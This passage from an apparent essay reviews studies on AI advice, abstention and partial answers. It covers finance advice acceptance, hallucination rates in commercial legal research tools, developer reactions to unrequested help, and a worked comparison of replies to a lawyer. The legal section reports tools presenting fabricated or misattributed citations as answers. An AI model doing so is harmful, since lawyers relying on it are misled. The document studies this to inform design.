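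In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied whether withholding some advice makes people more willing to take the rest. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group always received advice. The other read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, then saw "No advice available" twice.

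On the last two decisions, everyone received advice. Among the participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% of those who had seen the AI withhold advice switched to its recommendation, compared with 38% of those who had always received it. Among the rest, 68% switched after seeing the AI withhold advice and 73% after always receiving it, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase among self-rated experts to the reduced mental effort of having fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views.

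This supports the idea that experts tire of unnecessary advice, but these people rated their own expertise. Where the AI withheld advice from one group, it recommended a particular good option to the other, even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. The self-rated experts may therefore have reacted to that pointless advice rather than to the admissions. Switching on the last two decisions wasn't always an improvement, because it could mean swapping one good option for another.

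### Legal research tools

In law, the main evidence is about how the tools perform. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2024) put about 200 legal questions to three commercial AI research tools between March and May 2024 and had people with legal expertise grade the replies.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
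| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100%, and the average lengths leave out refusals.)

"Incomplete" here covers refusals, irrelevant replies and correct answers that cite no legal authority. A correct reply that addressed only part of the question counted as accurate if its citations were sound. The figures therefore don't measure how often the tools gave partial answers or admitted that they didn't know.

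Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete replies partly because it searched only articles by its publisher's lawyers, not court decisions and statutes. Yet it hallucinated almost as often as it answered accurately. A lawyer who sees a tool decline many questions can't assume that its other answers are reliable.

Some hallucinations were related information presented as an answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked about an opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, one tool cited a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer would have to open the case to discover that the judge was different. The researchers note that longer answers take substantially longer to check because the reader must verify every claim and citation. Westlaw's answers were the longest and contained the most hallucinations, and the researchers think the length partly explains the hallucinations.

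The rates are a poor guide to current tools, but lawyers still have to check the answers. They might therefore prefer short replies, although a lawyer who gets only "I don't know" has to do the research herself. There seems to be no study of which kind of reply they would choose.

### Developers and unrequested help

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, recorded how software developers responded to help they hadn't asked for. Fifteen professionals used the feature in their normal work for five days. It offered to suggest improvements to their code at three points:

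| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | Not reported |
| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The offers made after a rejected edit most resemble an assistant that fails to help and then adds alternatives. One developer said they felt "like advertisement". Unclear requests were more like questions with missing information, and developers opened nearly half of the offers that followed them. The comparison is loose because the assistant was not admitting a gap in its knowledge in either case, but it suggests that professionals may welcome the same kind of help at one moment and resent it at another.

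The developers also disagreed about how much detail they wanted. One wanted "fine-grained comments", while another saw "no need for explanation text". Both were experienced professionals using the same product, so a single setting for experts would have disappointed one of them.

The feature scored slightly above average on the System Usability Scale, at 72.8, but only 27% of the developers rated its suggestions as reliable. They took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion after an unrequested offer, compared with 101 seconds when they had started the conversation themselves. Kuo and colleagues see the shorter time as a gain in efficiency. It could also mean that developers examined the suggestions less closely, and the study did not measure whether the code they accepted was correct.

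In *Need Help?*, Chen, Mozannar and Zhu (2024) also found significant benefits from an assistant that offers programmers unrequested suggestions, though the benefits depended on the assistant's design.

Developers don't necessarily read everything an assistant produces. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) asked four software engineers about a program an AI agent had just written for them, and none correctly recalled how many functions it contained. When asked about their decision not to adjust the code, one answered, "It worked." Four people are too few to represent a profession, but their answers are a reason to flag uncertainty at the start of a long reply. Developers can run code to see whether it works, but there is no similarly quick test for a legal inference.

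### One legal question, three replies

The assistant could answer the lawyer's question about text messages in any of these ways:

1. "I don't know."
2. "I found no ruling. I searched the state's appeal court decisions up to last Friday, but not trial court rulings."
3. "I found no ruling in this state. A court would probably accept a text message, because the law requires only written notice and a court in the neighbouring state has accepted an email."

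How much time each reply saves depends on what she needs. Suppose it would take her 40 minutes to search the appeal court decisions and 20 to search the trial court rulings. If she also has to argue the point in court, she needs another 30 minutes to find the neighbouring decision and 15 to read it. With the list of sources, she spends 5 minutes spot-checking the appeal court search instead of repeating it. The remaining work, in minutes, is then:

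| Reply | She only needs to know whether a ruling exists | She also has to argue the point |
|---|---|---|
| Bare admission | 60 | 105 |
| List of sources searched | 25 | 70 |
| Flagged partial answer | 60 | 75 |
| Sources and partial answer together | 25 | 40 |

For the simpler task, the list of sources saves her 35 minutes. The partial answer saves no time, because she doesn't know where the assistant looked and has to repeat the whole search. It becomes useful when she has to build an argument, and is most useful together with the list. The list helps in a different way from the ferry fare, because it contains no information about the law.

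Accuracy could change the order. If the assistant's search missed a ruling, she might stop looking after reading the list, and a five-minute check might not reveal the mistake. The partial answer could also mislead her if the neighbouring state's law defines writing to include email and her own state's law does not. She would likely notice this when she read the decision, but a lawyer with a hearing in ten minutes might rely on "probably" without reading it.

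Her preference could differ from both. She might like the partial answer best because it gives her a position to take, even when the list would save more time. A test with practising lawyers would need to record which reply they chose, how long the work took and whether their conclusion was right.
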